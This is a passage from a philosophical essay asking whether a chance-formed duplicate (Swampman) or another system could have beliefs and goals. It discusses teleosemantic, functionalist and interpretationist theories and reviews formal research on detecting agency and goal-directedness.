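This is convincing when the thoughts are about particular people. Two women who look and sound the same would affect Swampman in the same way, so only a past could make his thoughts about one rather than the other. But Millikan's examples do not establish her conclusion that, without a history, there are no limits at all on what he is thinking about. Although they leave open whether his word "apple" covers a cunningly altered apple, they do not make it equally plausible that the word refers to the Eiffel Tower. Moreover, philosophers still disagree about what the frog sees, even though it has a very long history.

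### Is it believable that he has no thoughts?

Neander explains why people find the verdict absurd. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is a product of selection, so we are used to inferring a purpose from an intricate structure. She thinks this habit misleads us about Swampman. Dretske makes a similar point with a replica of his old Tercel, assembled by a storm in a junkyard. The needle on the replica's fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel. We want to say that the gauge is broken, but nobody made it to do anything. This may be right about gauges, whose meaning is derived, like that of the vending machine's inner state, but it is much less persuasive about a man who tells you that he has a headache.

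In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau explains why he stopped telling people to distrust the intuition. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it was all right to eat Swamppeople. Papineau first replied that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that cows are presumably conscious too, and most people eat them. On the usual view, killing a person is worse because a person has plans and relationships, and a creature without contentful states has no plans. Papineau agreed that killing a Swampman for meat would clearly be wrong.

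Papineau now defends teleosemantics by comparing it to chemistry. Our everyday idea of water describes something that plays a certain role, the colourless, tasteless stuff that we can drink. Chemists discovered that H₂O plays that role. A thirsty traveller who found an oasis filled with some other liquid that played the same role would drink it gladly, but this wouldn't prove the chemists wrong, because they only said what plays the role in the actual world. Likewise, Papineau says, our everyday ideas of belief and desire describe a role, and in the actual world states with a history of selection play it. In an imaginary world with a Swampman, something else might play it, and we would care about him because we care about the role.

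On Papineau's account, whether Swampman has beliefs depends on how we use the word "belief" when we talk about imaginary cases, and teleosemantics can accept either usage. This protects the theory, but it also means that this version of teleosemantics gives us no reason to think a chance-formed agent would lack intentions. Peter Schulte has objected that teleosemantics can't reduce thought to selection if it admits that a Swampman with thoughts is even possible. The objection seems sound, because if something without a history could do everything a belief does and count as a belief, having a history would not be what makes a state a belief.

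Papineau also concedes that many *actual* Swamppeople would refute the theory, but he assumes there are none. An everlasting universe that keeps fluctuating should eventually produce some. His defence would then depend on an unsettled question in cosmology, which is odd for a theory of belief.

Millikan still denies that Swampman has beliefs. She defines a real kind as a group whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about the rest by studying a few, as a student learns about frogs by dissecting one. Humans are a real kind because their genes are copied from a common stock and selection keeps weeding out harmful variants. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same molecular structure. But it does not follow that you and Swampman belong to one. Millikan accepts the inference that humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, so Swampman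 probably does too, but she denies that anything connects humans in general with Swampman. Lightning could equally have made something slightly different from a man, or something slightly different from that, and so on to starfish and the Eiffel Tower, and no science could cover everything in that series. She thinks that "belief", like "human", names something in our lineage. Without a lineage, she argues, there are no standards for using a brain correctly, so if Swampman's brain would make good soup, that is as much its function as thinking is.

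She is right that there could be no science of things made by lightning, but nobody would need one to understand Swampman. A doctor who knew how he is built would give him the same antibiotic as Davidson, and a psychologist who knew this could predict that he will forget a telephone number if someone interrupts him. The argument shows that Swampman is not human. It shows that he has no beliefs only if having a belief requires a certain history, as being human does and having a blister does not, and whether belief requires such a history is the question in dispute.

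### The first creature of its kind

In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) tries to restate the objection without an imaginary creature. At some point in evolution, an animal must have been the first to have a state that represents anything. Suppose a mutation gives one animal, which he calls C1, a new inner state that occurs when a certain danger is near and makes the animal avoid it. C1 lives longer and leaves many offspring with the same state. The offspring's state has a history of selection, though a short one, so according to teleosemantics it can represent the danger. C1's state has no such history, so according to the same theory it represents nothing, even though C1 behaves exactly as its offspring do.

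One might reply that traits evolve gradually. Peters answers that a first representation must still have appeared at some point, however little it differed from what came before, and that since this happened with every new type of representation, there must have been a great many creatures like C1. But it is doubtful that there had to be a first representation, since a man who loses his hair one strand at a time becomes bald without any particular strand making him bald.

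Even if such creatures existed, they would be a weaker objection to teleosemantics than Swampman is. Few people have a strong conviction about whether a primitive animal's newest inner state is a representation, but almost everyone has one about a man who greets them in English. C1 also has ancestors, and its other organs have functions. It also does not seem absurd to say that the first heart-like structure that happened to push fluid around a body did not yet have the function of doing so.

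Peters mentions a related worry, raised by Graham Macdonald, that if C1's state does not represent anything, selection cannot have favoured it for representing. Teleosemanticists can accept this. Selection favoured the state because it made animals avoid a danger when there was one, so later copies have the function of doing that.

### Writing in a cloud of gas

Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, describes a possible problem with dropping history and saying that a state is about something if it has the right structure now. The atoms in a gas pass through a huge number of arrangements, and there is a lot of gas in the universe, so somewhere, for an instant, some of it probably spells out "1+1=2". If a pattern can have a meaning just because it fits the facts as well as a pattern that someone made to fit them, then this arrangement of gas is a true statement of arithmetic.

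Demski distinguishes two senses in which something can be "optimized" to reflect the world. It is *historically* optimized if a process such as evolution or learning made it fit the world, and *structurally* optimized if we can predict its features well by assuming that it fits. The gas and Swampman are optimized only in the structural sense. Demski thinks that we can choose either sense, but we then have to treat the gas and Swampman alike. If Swampman's thoughts are meaningful from the start, then the gas is meaningful too.

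James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's essay, thinks that we can avoid this. In a frog, one mechanism produces a state and another uses it to aim the tongue. The gas has no such mechanisms. Nothing in it produced the "2" because of the "1+1", and nothing will use the result. Swampman has both kinds of mechanism, so he could have thoughts even if the pattern in the gas means nothing. This seems right. In the gas, as in the coin-tossing box, chance produced the right output but no mechanism for working it out. Demski's example shows that matching the facts isn't enough to give a pattern meaning, but it doesn't show that the missing ingredient is a history.

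Other philosophers still tie content to function but make functions depend less on the past. On Bence Nanay's theory, for example, a part has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes would have a function as soon as he exists.

### How soon could a history begin?

If an intention needs a history, the required length of that history still matters. Evolution takes generations, but teleosemanticists have never relied on it alone. Papineau and Dretske both allow that learning can give a state its function, and Justin Garson has proposed a broader definition of selection. In evolution, successful variants make more copies of themselves. Garson argues that selection should also include cases where some members of a group last longer than others because of what they do, even if none makes copies. Connections between nerve cells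 would then qualify, because the brain keeps some and loses others depending on how they perform.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, the relevant functions can come from evolution, from learning through feedback, or from how a behaviour has helped an individual organism persist. The behaviour must also reach its result reliably in a range of circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think his conditions are too easy to meet, so that systems that represent nothing would count as representing something.

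Lalor requires the least time. He agrees that a state needs a causal reason for its continued presence, but sees nothing to prevent one from arising during a single act. Suppose Lalor was about to wave away a fly when his double formed. The double's hand starts to move too. He will soon stop if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, he will follow it with his eyes and keep waving, and what he sees will sustain the states that control his hand. Lalor claims that from then on those states are about the fly.

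Lalor holds that the double has to acquire his concepts one at a time, though he can do so very quickly. He rejected a more generous view, on which the double acquires them all as soon as he has a home planet or a community, because it would let the double think about beech trees without any connection to one. If the double wants to climb a beech and asks a passer-by where to find one, the answer connects him to beeches through the passer-by's knowledge of them. Lalor suggests that the wish might be about beeches even earlier, once the search has produced some feedback.

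Millikan and Neander deny that Swampman can learn. Without an evolutionary history, they think, he lacks even the basic perceptions to learn from, so he can only "replica-learn". Lalor answers that when Swampman's eyes focus on a tree, his brain goes on devoting resources to certain nerve cells because they match the tree's edges. He sees no principled reason to accept a million years of such feedback but not a second of it. The man on the electrified pole gives a better reason for doubt. His grip also has an effect that keeps it in place, as does any self-sustaining process. If Lalor's condition is to give a state content, he needs something to exclude these cases, and his account of feedback does not clearly provide it.

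Swampman also has an unusual difficulty with learning, because his brain is a replica of Davidson's and already contains what Davidson learned. He has nothing to learn about opening doors or finding the kitchen. Learning in Dretske's sense gives a state control over behaviour that it did not control before, but the states behind Swampman's inherited habits control his behaviour from the start. He might therefore learn the way to a new restaurant, and have a real reason for turning left on the way, before he has a real reason for anything he does at home. The obvious way to avoid this result is to count the feedback that maintains a habit as well as the feedback that creates it. Defenders of selected-effect functions make a similar point about evolution, that selection still acts on an established trait if it keeps removing harmful mutations.

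In his first minute, Swampman sees the edges of a tree and waves at a fly. On Lalor's view, he already has perceptions of both. The selection Garson describes would hardly have begun, because it takes time for some connections to outlast others. By Davidson's standard, Swampman has had his first contact with a tree but has not yet had any with the people whose names he can pronounce.

By the end of the day, Swampman has eaten, avoided traffic and talked to several of Davidson's friends. Suppose that he jumped out of the way of a car that morning. The state that made him jump still exists in the afternoon because it saved him. His hair colour also still exists because he jumped, but it did nothing to save him, just as thumping did nothing to preserve the heart. On a theory like Shea's, getting out of the way of cars could now have a function. Survival may therefore be one of the first things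 that Swampman's behaviour is for, since each day he survives provides some of the history that a function requires. It does not follow that he thinks about his own future. He is also starting to meet Davidson's requirement for having thoughts about the friends, though Davidson never said how much contact is enough.

After a year, Swampman would have encountered almost everything he regularly talks about, so he would have ordinary thoughts and intentions on all but the most demanding views. His knowledge would still have gaps, as anyone's does. He could talk about Davidson's wedding because other people had told him about it, but he would be wrong to think he was there. If he had never come across molybdenum or anyone who mentions it, his word for it might still refer to nothing.

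If basic functions can come only from evolution, a swampman would not acquire them by living for a year, or even fifty. Lalor imagines a race of swampmen who reproduce, and argues that the second generation would have a history of selection because the first was fit enough to produce it. Strangely, a swampman's daughter could then believe that it is raining, while her father, who taught her the word "rain", could not.

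A Boltzmann brain cannot acquire content in any of these ways. Lalor describes a Swampman who moves from planet to planet so quickly that he never completes an act of perception. Each planet has a different species of insect that looks like a fly. Lalor concludes that this Swampman has no thoughts about any of them, because he has had no settled contact with anything. A lone Boltzmann brain is worse off, since it falls apart before its connections could compete, and it gets no feedback from outside. On these theories, its apparent memory of a birthday party is not about anything, so it is neither true nor false.

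If so, a Boltzmann brain could not wonder whether it is a Boltzmann brain, so anyone who does wonder could be sure that she is not one. Putnam made an argument of the same form about brains in vats. The argument offers little reassurance, because a Boltzmann brain could be in the same physical state as a person who has just been convinced by the argument.

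## Can present organisation be enough for beliefs and goals?

According to functionalism, Swampman wants to live if a state in his head does what a wish to live does. Suppose he jumped out of the way of a car. Suppose he would also have taken a pill if a doctor had told him he would die without it, and would have stayed off a frozen pond if he had thought the ice was thin. He then has such a state, so a functionalist would say he wants to live. If a desire needs a history, though, he did not jump because he wanted to live.

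The American philosopher David Lewis worked out one of the best-known versions of this theory. He started from truisms about the mind, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Together, the truisms describe a network of states, each with typical causes and typical effects on behaviour and other states. The desire for food is whatever state occupies a certain place in this network, just as a valve is whatever opens and closes to control a flow. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson defend a similar theory and have criticised theories that make content depend on selection.

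The whole network matters because the same action can come from different desires. A man may jump off the road because he wants to live and thinks a car is coming, or because he wants a coin and thinks there is one in the gutter. We can tell these desires apart only by what he would do if his beliefs were different. Swampman's brain would respond to every such change exactly as Davidson's would, so on this theory Swampman has Davidson's desires as soon as he exists.

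A chance-formed creature that duplicated nobody could be a harder case. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. He held that the man is in pain, because the same state has the usual causes and effects in other people. But he denied that an oddly wired creature could be in pain if it were the only one of its kind, because there would be nobody to compare it with. Many of Norton's "batty brains" would probably be in this position. Swampman is not, because his states work in him as they do in other people.

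### Fitting thoughts to the world

A state's place in a network does not obviously settle what the state is about. Lewis had a separate theory of this, which Stalnaker (2004) sets out and criticises in *Lewis on Intentionality*. Lewis stated it for language, although he would have preferred to begin with thought. The theory treats everything a speaker accepts as one long description of the world, and the right interpretation of the speaker's words is the one that brings this description closest to being true. It interprets all the words at once, so "Jack" and "Jill" might be interpreted together, as names for the two people who stand in a certain relation to each other.

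The fit only has to be approximate. If it had to be perfect, a single false belief would leave all of a person's words referring to nothing.

Hilary Putnam objected that this makes interpretation far too easy. If a word can stand for any collection of things, however arbitrary, we can find an interpretation that makes almost any consistent set of sentences true. Lewis therefore required words to stand for fairly natural properties. "Dog" may stand for being a dog, but not for being either a dog seen before noon or a teapot. Putnam replied that this requirement is just one more sentence in need of interpretation. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to *meet* the requirement, whether or not the speaker has ever heard of it. Stalnaker finds this answer convincing but doubts that the theory gives people's thoughts the right contents, because it makes even the simplest statement refer implicitly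 to everything the speaker believes.

On this theory, Swampman can have beliefs about particular people. He believes that he married a woman who lives in a certain house and answers to a certain name. He never married anyone, but Davidson's wife fits the rest of the description better than anyone else, so his false belief is about her. The description can also mention causes. For Lewis, "Socrates" might mean the person who plays a certain role in explaining why the speaker and others use that name. Socrates played no part in producing Swampman, but he is part of the reason Swampman's neighbours use the name, so he may still fit the description.

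Lewis's theory also makes it easier for a Boltzmann brain to have beliefs than theories that require a history do. On his theory, the content of a whole set of beliefs is that there are things related to one another in the way the beliefs describe. If there are no such things, the beliefs are false but still have content. A Boltzmann brain could then wonder whether it is a Boltzmann brain, so a thinker's ability to wonder this would not prove that it isn't one.

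### What an interpreter would find

Davidson's verdict on Swampman is surprising because his own theory of meaning seems to imply the opposite. He explained meaning by imagining an interpreter who does not know a speaker's language. The interpreter notes which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances, assumes that the speaker is mostly right about what is in front of him, and works out his beliefs and the meanings of his words together. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn in this way is all there is to know about what the speaker means. An interpreter who observed Swampman in this way would conclude that he speaks English.

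Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out this tension. Goldberg (2012), in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, agrees but thinks they underestimated it. He argues that Davidson held two incompatible accounts of meaning. Both tie a word's meaning to a suitable person's responses to it, but the theory of interpretation seems to depend on responses someone *could* have, whereas the verdict on Swampman depends on responses someone *did* have.

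Davidson could reply that the interpreter needs to see which things cause the speaker to accept which sentences, and that in Swampman's first minute nothing has yet caused him to accept anything. This fits Davidson's remark that Swampman only needs time. But the reply works only if the interpreter must ignore what Swampman would say if someone showed him the moon. If she can consider this, she can interpret him from the start, because he would say what Davidson would have said. It is hard to see why she should ignore it, since she doesn't conclude that an ordinary speaker stops meaning anything by his words when he is silent.

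*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the view that having beliefs consists in being interpretable. On the pure version, a system has beliefs if an interpreter could make sense of it by attributing beliefs to it. The supplemented version also requires certain background conditions. Davidson's treatment of Swampman in effect adds one such condition, that the system has had past contact with the world.

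Daniel Dennett's theory has no such condition about the past. He distinguished three "stances" we can take to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that it will work as its maker intended. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, something is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well from the intentional stance. To predict from physics that Swampman will be at a restaurant at one o'clock, we would have to track an enormous number of molecules. We could predict it much more easily by knowing that he has promised to meet a friend there.

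Some critics say this shows only that it is useful to talk *as if* the thing had beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) answers a critic who says this about machines. It argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of the intentional stance is at least good evidence of real agency, especially if we cannot explain the behaviour without it. This seems right, but evidence of beliefs can mislead. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic list of sensible conversations. The intentional stance would predict its replies very well, but a functionalist can deny that the machine has beliefs, because it has no states that combine to produce the replies.

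### Returning to a course

A simpler test, which leaves beliefs aside, is whether behaviour aims at anything. The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity, and Babcock and McShea adopt both in *Agency as Internal Control*. Persistence here means that something returns to its path after a disturbance knocks it off, not that it continues to exist. Plasticity means that it can find the path from many starting points.

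Babcock and McShea's main example is the dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung and heads away from the pile before another beetle can steal it. It keeps to its course over stones and through grass, and gets away from the pile wherever it starts. It steers by the polarised light in the sky, and when researchers used small shields to block beetles' view upwards, the beetles could no longer find their way. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour gets its direction from a larger "field" around the thing that moves, in this case the light. The beetle's nervous system has to be able to use the light, but nothing in its head could indicate which way it is facing now, so a beetle made by lightning under the same sky would walk just as straight.

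The test is very easy to pass. A marble pushed to any point on the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Babcock and McShea accept this kind of result. They say a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom, but is not an agent, because it controls no part of itself. They compare a swimmer carried away from a beach by a current against his will with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. Both are goal-directed in Babcock and McShea's sense, but only the second is acting as an agent, because the states that direct his movement are part of him.

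*A Matter of Time* (2026) also denies that recovering from disturbances is enough for agency. It requires an agent to adjust what it does in light of things that have not happened yet. The marble does not do this, but Swampman does if he takes an umbrella because the sky looks dark.

### Ten choices out of ten

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how behaviour can be evidence of a goal. A creature comes to ten forks in a path, with food on one side of each, and goes to the food all ten times. It may be a food-seeker that makes a mistake one time in ten, or its choices may be as random as the toss of a coin. The chance of ten successes is:

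- 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for the food-seeker
- 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for the coin-flipper

Suppose we initially put the chance that the creature was a food-seeker at 1%. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply each explanation's prior probability by how likely it made the result. The new probability of a food-seeker is 0.01 × 0.35 / (0.01 × 0.35 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 78%.

For a creature thrown together at random, a prior of 1% is very generous. If food-seekers were as rare among random creatures as replicators were among random BFF strings, about one in 29 million, ten successes would raise the probability that the creature is a food-seeker to only about 1 in 80,000. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so it would take 30 in a row to make a food-seeker more likely than a coin-flipper.

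Having a goal is a lasting disposition, so it affects choices a creature has not made yet. Among a million coin-flippers, about 977 would go to the food all ten times by luck, and someone who saw only those 977 might think they all wanted food. But about half of them would go the wrong way at the next fork, and after ten more forks only about one would still have a perfect record. A real food-seeker would keep choosing correctly nine times out of ten.

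More forks will not rule out every other explanation. Suppose the creature has a simple reflex that turns it towards the stronger smell, and the reflex also fails one time in ten. This explanation also gives ten successes a probability of 0.35, and it will predict exactly as well as the food-seeker explanation as long as the stronger smell comes from the side with the food. To tell the two explanations apart, we have to change the circumstances, for example by piping the smell of food to the empty side and seeing whether the creature learns to ignore it.

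### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use the same kind of reasoning to turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps each input to a response. They describe an "agent" by a goal and the assumption that it usually does what best achieves that goal. They start with a probability of one half for each description and use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does.

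They tried this on a yellow triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations with four moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. Described as an agent, it could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. The table shows how well each description predicted the triangle's path. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

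| What the triangle did | Error as a device | Error as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned when it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
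| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

An agent can pass the test without being efficient or sticking to one goal. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon was better evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because it was much longer and ended somewhere that is hard to reach by accident. The path that changed direction looked like an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent's error rose to 92.1, which was worse than the device's.

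However, the method classified the triangle as an agent even though the experimenters chose its moves and nothing inside it was aiming at a balloon. Arguably, the real agent was the triangle together with the person steering it, but the calculation could not have shown that. The method also allows only two answers, "agent" and "device", so it classifies a random path as probably a device even though neither description predicts the path well.

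The result also depends on what counts as a device. If any computer program counts, then so does a program that works out the best route to a goal and takes it. The device description can then imitate the agent description with a fixed amount of extra length. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalising programs that take a long time to run.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects more generally to inferring agency from behaviour alone, because behaviour then becomes our standard of agency and can easily mislead us about what is going on inside. The paper recommends looking at the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. This would only strengthen the argument that Swampman is an agent, since he has all of Davidson's mechanisms.

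### Changing how the world works

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) take another approach in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They contrast a firm, which would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price, with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe but would not change if the pipe were wider. They argue that the 2018 method might mistake the rock for an agent because the method considers only what a system actually does.

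In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slides to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The test goes like this:

1. Find out which way the mouse usually goes. If it wants cheese, it should go right.
2. Change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, and give it time to find this out.
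3. See whether its behaviour changes. A mouse that wants cheese should now head left, because that will usually take it to the right.
4. Return the ice to normal, move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and check again.
5. Break the link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets cheese. A mouse that cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice.

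If the mouse passes, its choice of direction is a decision and the cheese is its goal. The last step separates an agent's ultimate goals from what it pursues only as a means.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that made it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold and make the room colder, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

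Swampman passes this test without a history because he can adapt by himself. If someone told him that the steering in his car now worked backwards, he would turn the wheel the other way, so the test does not need to take into account the lightning that made him. A thermostat made by lightning would fail, because neither it nor the lightning would have adapted if the thermostat had been connected to a cooler instead of a heater. On this test, a system formed by chance can be an agent, but only if it can do its own adapting.

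The Z80 replicators are an intermediate case. After the experimenters disabled LDIR, no single program developed a new way to copy itself, but variation and selection produced one. If a thermostat meets the standard when considered together with its designers, a population of programs might meet it when considered together with the selection acting on it. The population has no beliefs about copying, which is a reason to be careful with that standard.

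*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for how goal-directed a system is. It measures how much better we can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a goal, more or less competently, than by assuming that it acts at random. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting cheese-seeking model gives that choice a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random model, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19.

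A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because neither pattern looks accidental. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. In the illustration with ten forks, ten successes give an estimate of 0.69 per choice and 6.9 in total, the natural logarithm of 1,024. If the creature were one of the lucky coin-flippers, the estimate would fall towards zero as it made more choices.

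MacDermott and colleagues also ran experiments in a simulated world with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. When they enlarged the goal area, the best possible behaviour scored lower for goal-directedness towards it, because reaching it was easier and so was weaker evidence that anything was aiming at it. Similarly, hitting a barn is weaker evidence of what someone was aiming at than hitting a coin.

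But the score describes a system only under the conditions in which it was measured. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests like those in *Discovering Agents* could help separate real goals from ones that only happen to fit.

Failing a test is also ambiguous, because a creature may want the cheese and be bad at getting it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) discusses this problem and combines several methods to study an agent built from a language model. The experimenters first checked what the agent could do, then altered its surroundings and examined its internal states. The agent kept working towards its goal when the changes didn't make the task harder, but irrelevant things that looked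 like goals also influenced it.

If a creature that arose by chance copes with many new situations, it probably does so through a compact mechanism. It could in principle pass any set of tests by having a separate reflex for each, but this is much less likely. Suppose that it responds correctly in 1,000 different situations, with two possible responses in each. If each response were a separate accident, the chance of getting them all right would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a mechanism that could specify all the responses took only 200 bits to describe, the chance of getting it would be about 1 in 2²⁰⁰. Both are very unlikely, but the mechanism is about 2⁸⁰⁰ times more likely than the separate accidents.

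### Does the observer decide?

All these tests require somebody to choose how to describe the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes agency relative to a "reference frame", as speed is. They use a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any one of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

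Whether something counts as an agent may depend on how we describe it. We could treat a blind man's stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings. If our description left out the wrecking ball that knocked down a wall, the wall could count as the source of its own fall. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We can also say that a machine with one fixed rule adapts, because its outputs vary with its inputs, or that it never changes, because its rule stays the same. Kenton and colleagues accept a limited version of this point. In their method, if we describe a mouse seeking cheese but leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

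McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how freely we can attribute goals. They ask whether a system's behaviour would be the best way of reaching some goal in some environment, which need not be the real one. The environment stands for what the system believes, and the event that counts as success stands for what it wants. They find that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, we could say that a rock wants something that will happen whatever it does, so lying still is as good a strategy as any.

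A stricter version requires the behaviour to be the *only* best way of reaching the goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems meeting this requirement are exactly those that do not behave randomly, which would include a clock. They don't consider this a defect, because they regard the intentional stance as an optional way of looking at a system and do not claim to identify true agents.

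*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) takes a similar view of beliefs. It holds that the observer chooses how to interpret a system, and that if it makes sense to ask which interpretation is correct, the answer must depend on something outside the system, such as its designer's intention. A chance-formed agent has no designer, so on this view there would be no fact about what it believes. But Davidson had no designer either, so if the argument works, no one has definite beliefs unless evolution can take the designer's place.

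Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples involve impossible or unavoidable goals. If there is no cheese, a mouse looking for some can do no better than wander at random, and if every path leads into a black hole, we cannot tell from the mouse's path whether it was trying to get there. These cases show only that we cannot infer a goal from behaviour that makes no difference to whether the goal is reached, which is why the 2024 score is zero in such cases. We could learn more by putting the mouse somewhere its behaviour does make a difference.

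A more serious problem for theories that rely on present organisation is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Further experiments, such as offering it cream cheese, can rule out some possibilities but never leave just one. Theories that rely on selection have the same problem, since different versions give different answers about whether the frog's state is about food or about small, dark, moving things. So the problem is no reason to think that a history fixes a goal. Swampman's goals would be easier to identify than the frog's, because we could ask him.

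The observer's choice of frame matters less than this discussion suggests. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but whether it will hit the car on the crossing does not. Likewise, people may disagree about whether to call a mouse goal-directed, but whether it will change direction if someone moves the cheese does not depend on anyone's point of view. The better tests measure facts of this sort, which are the same for Swampman as for Davidson. If we describe the two by what they do, and would do, now, any frame that makes Davidson an agent makes Swampman one too. We can treat them differently only by choosing a frame that includes their pasts.

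### Rocks and thermostats

People often object that if present organisation is enough, rocks and thermometers will have beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* explains Dennett's reply, which is that the intentional stance has to explain a system *better* than we could explain it as a physical object or an artefact. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a particular curve, whereas physics explains the whole path. So we gain nothing by attributing a desire to the stone.

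This reply works for rocks but not quite for thermostats. Dennett regarded the thermostat as about the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense. Orseau and colleagues point out that "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description is clearly better. They contrast this with a network that plays the board game Go well without looking ahead. A full description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. Having a desire then seems to depend partly on how complicated the alternative description is, which is odd, because a very complicated thermostat would have no more desire than a simple one.

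Functionalists have a better answer. A thermostat has one state that both registers the cold and turns on the heater. That state has nothing to combine with, so we can't distinguish what the thermostat believes the temperature is from what it wants the temperature to be. A woman who feels cold may light a fire, put on a coat or decide to put up with it, depending on what else she believes and wants. If her heater started to blow out cold air, she would turn it off. We need to attribute both beliefs and desires to her because the two can vary separately.

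Some philosophers require less for belief. *AI Wellbeing* says that on Robert Stalnaker's or Ruth Barcan Marcus's theory, a simple learning program could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. A thermostat might then have a very simple belief or two. Accepting this does little harm if we remember that such a belief would not give the thermostat plans or any idea of itself.

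Something with one feedback loop is far more likely to arise by chance than something with a network of beliefs and desires. So if one feedback loop is enough for goal-directedness, most goal-directed things that arise by chance will be more like thermostats than like Swampman, and will have no real beliefs or desires.

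## Does consciousness give a chance-formed mind its aboutness?

Some philosophers think that some mental states are about things because of what it is like to be in them. A thermostat made by lightning presumably feels nothing when the room gets cold, and these philosophers would say this is why it has no thoughts about the cold.

Philosophers call this phenomenal intentionality. "Phenomenal" refers to the felt side of the mind, such as the pain of a headache or the look of a ripe tomato. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), most defenders of the view also hold that all other mental states get their aboutness at least partly from these felt states. A few, including Angela Mendelovici, hold that no other states are really about anything.

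The view contradicts a common division of the mind into sensations, which have a feel but are not about anything, and beliefs and desires, which are about things but have no feel. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject both claims. They point out that when you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as a property of the pen and the pen as lying in a certain place. Even a pain seems to have a particular location, which is why a person can feel one in an amputated foot.

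Horgan and Tienson think conscious thoughts have a feel too. You can take "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about going to see your aunt or about having her to stay. The words sound the same in your head, but the two readings feel different. A carpenter who reaches into a cupboard for a chisel while talking about philosophy has a conscious thought about where the chisel is, although he does not put it into words.

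Not everyone finds this when they introspect. The philosopher Robert Wilson twice tried thinking that George Bush was President. The first time, he experienced sounds and images of a speech on CNN. The second time, after doodling and wandering around the room, he noticed nothing distinctive. Mendelovici agrees that thoughts have only a thin feel, and concludes that they have less content than we suppose.

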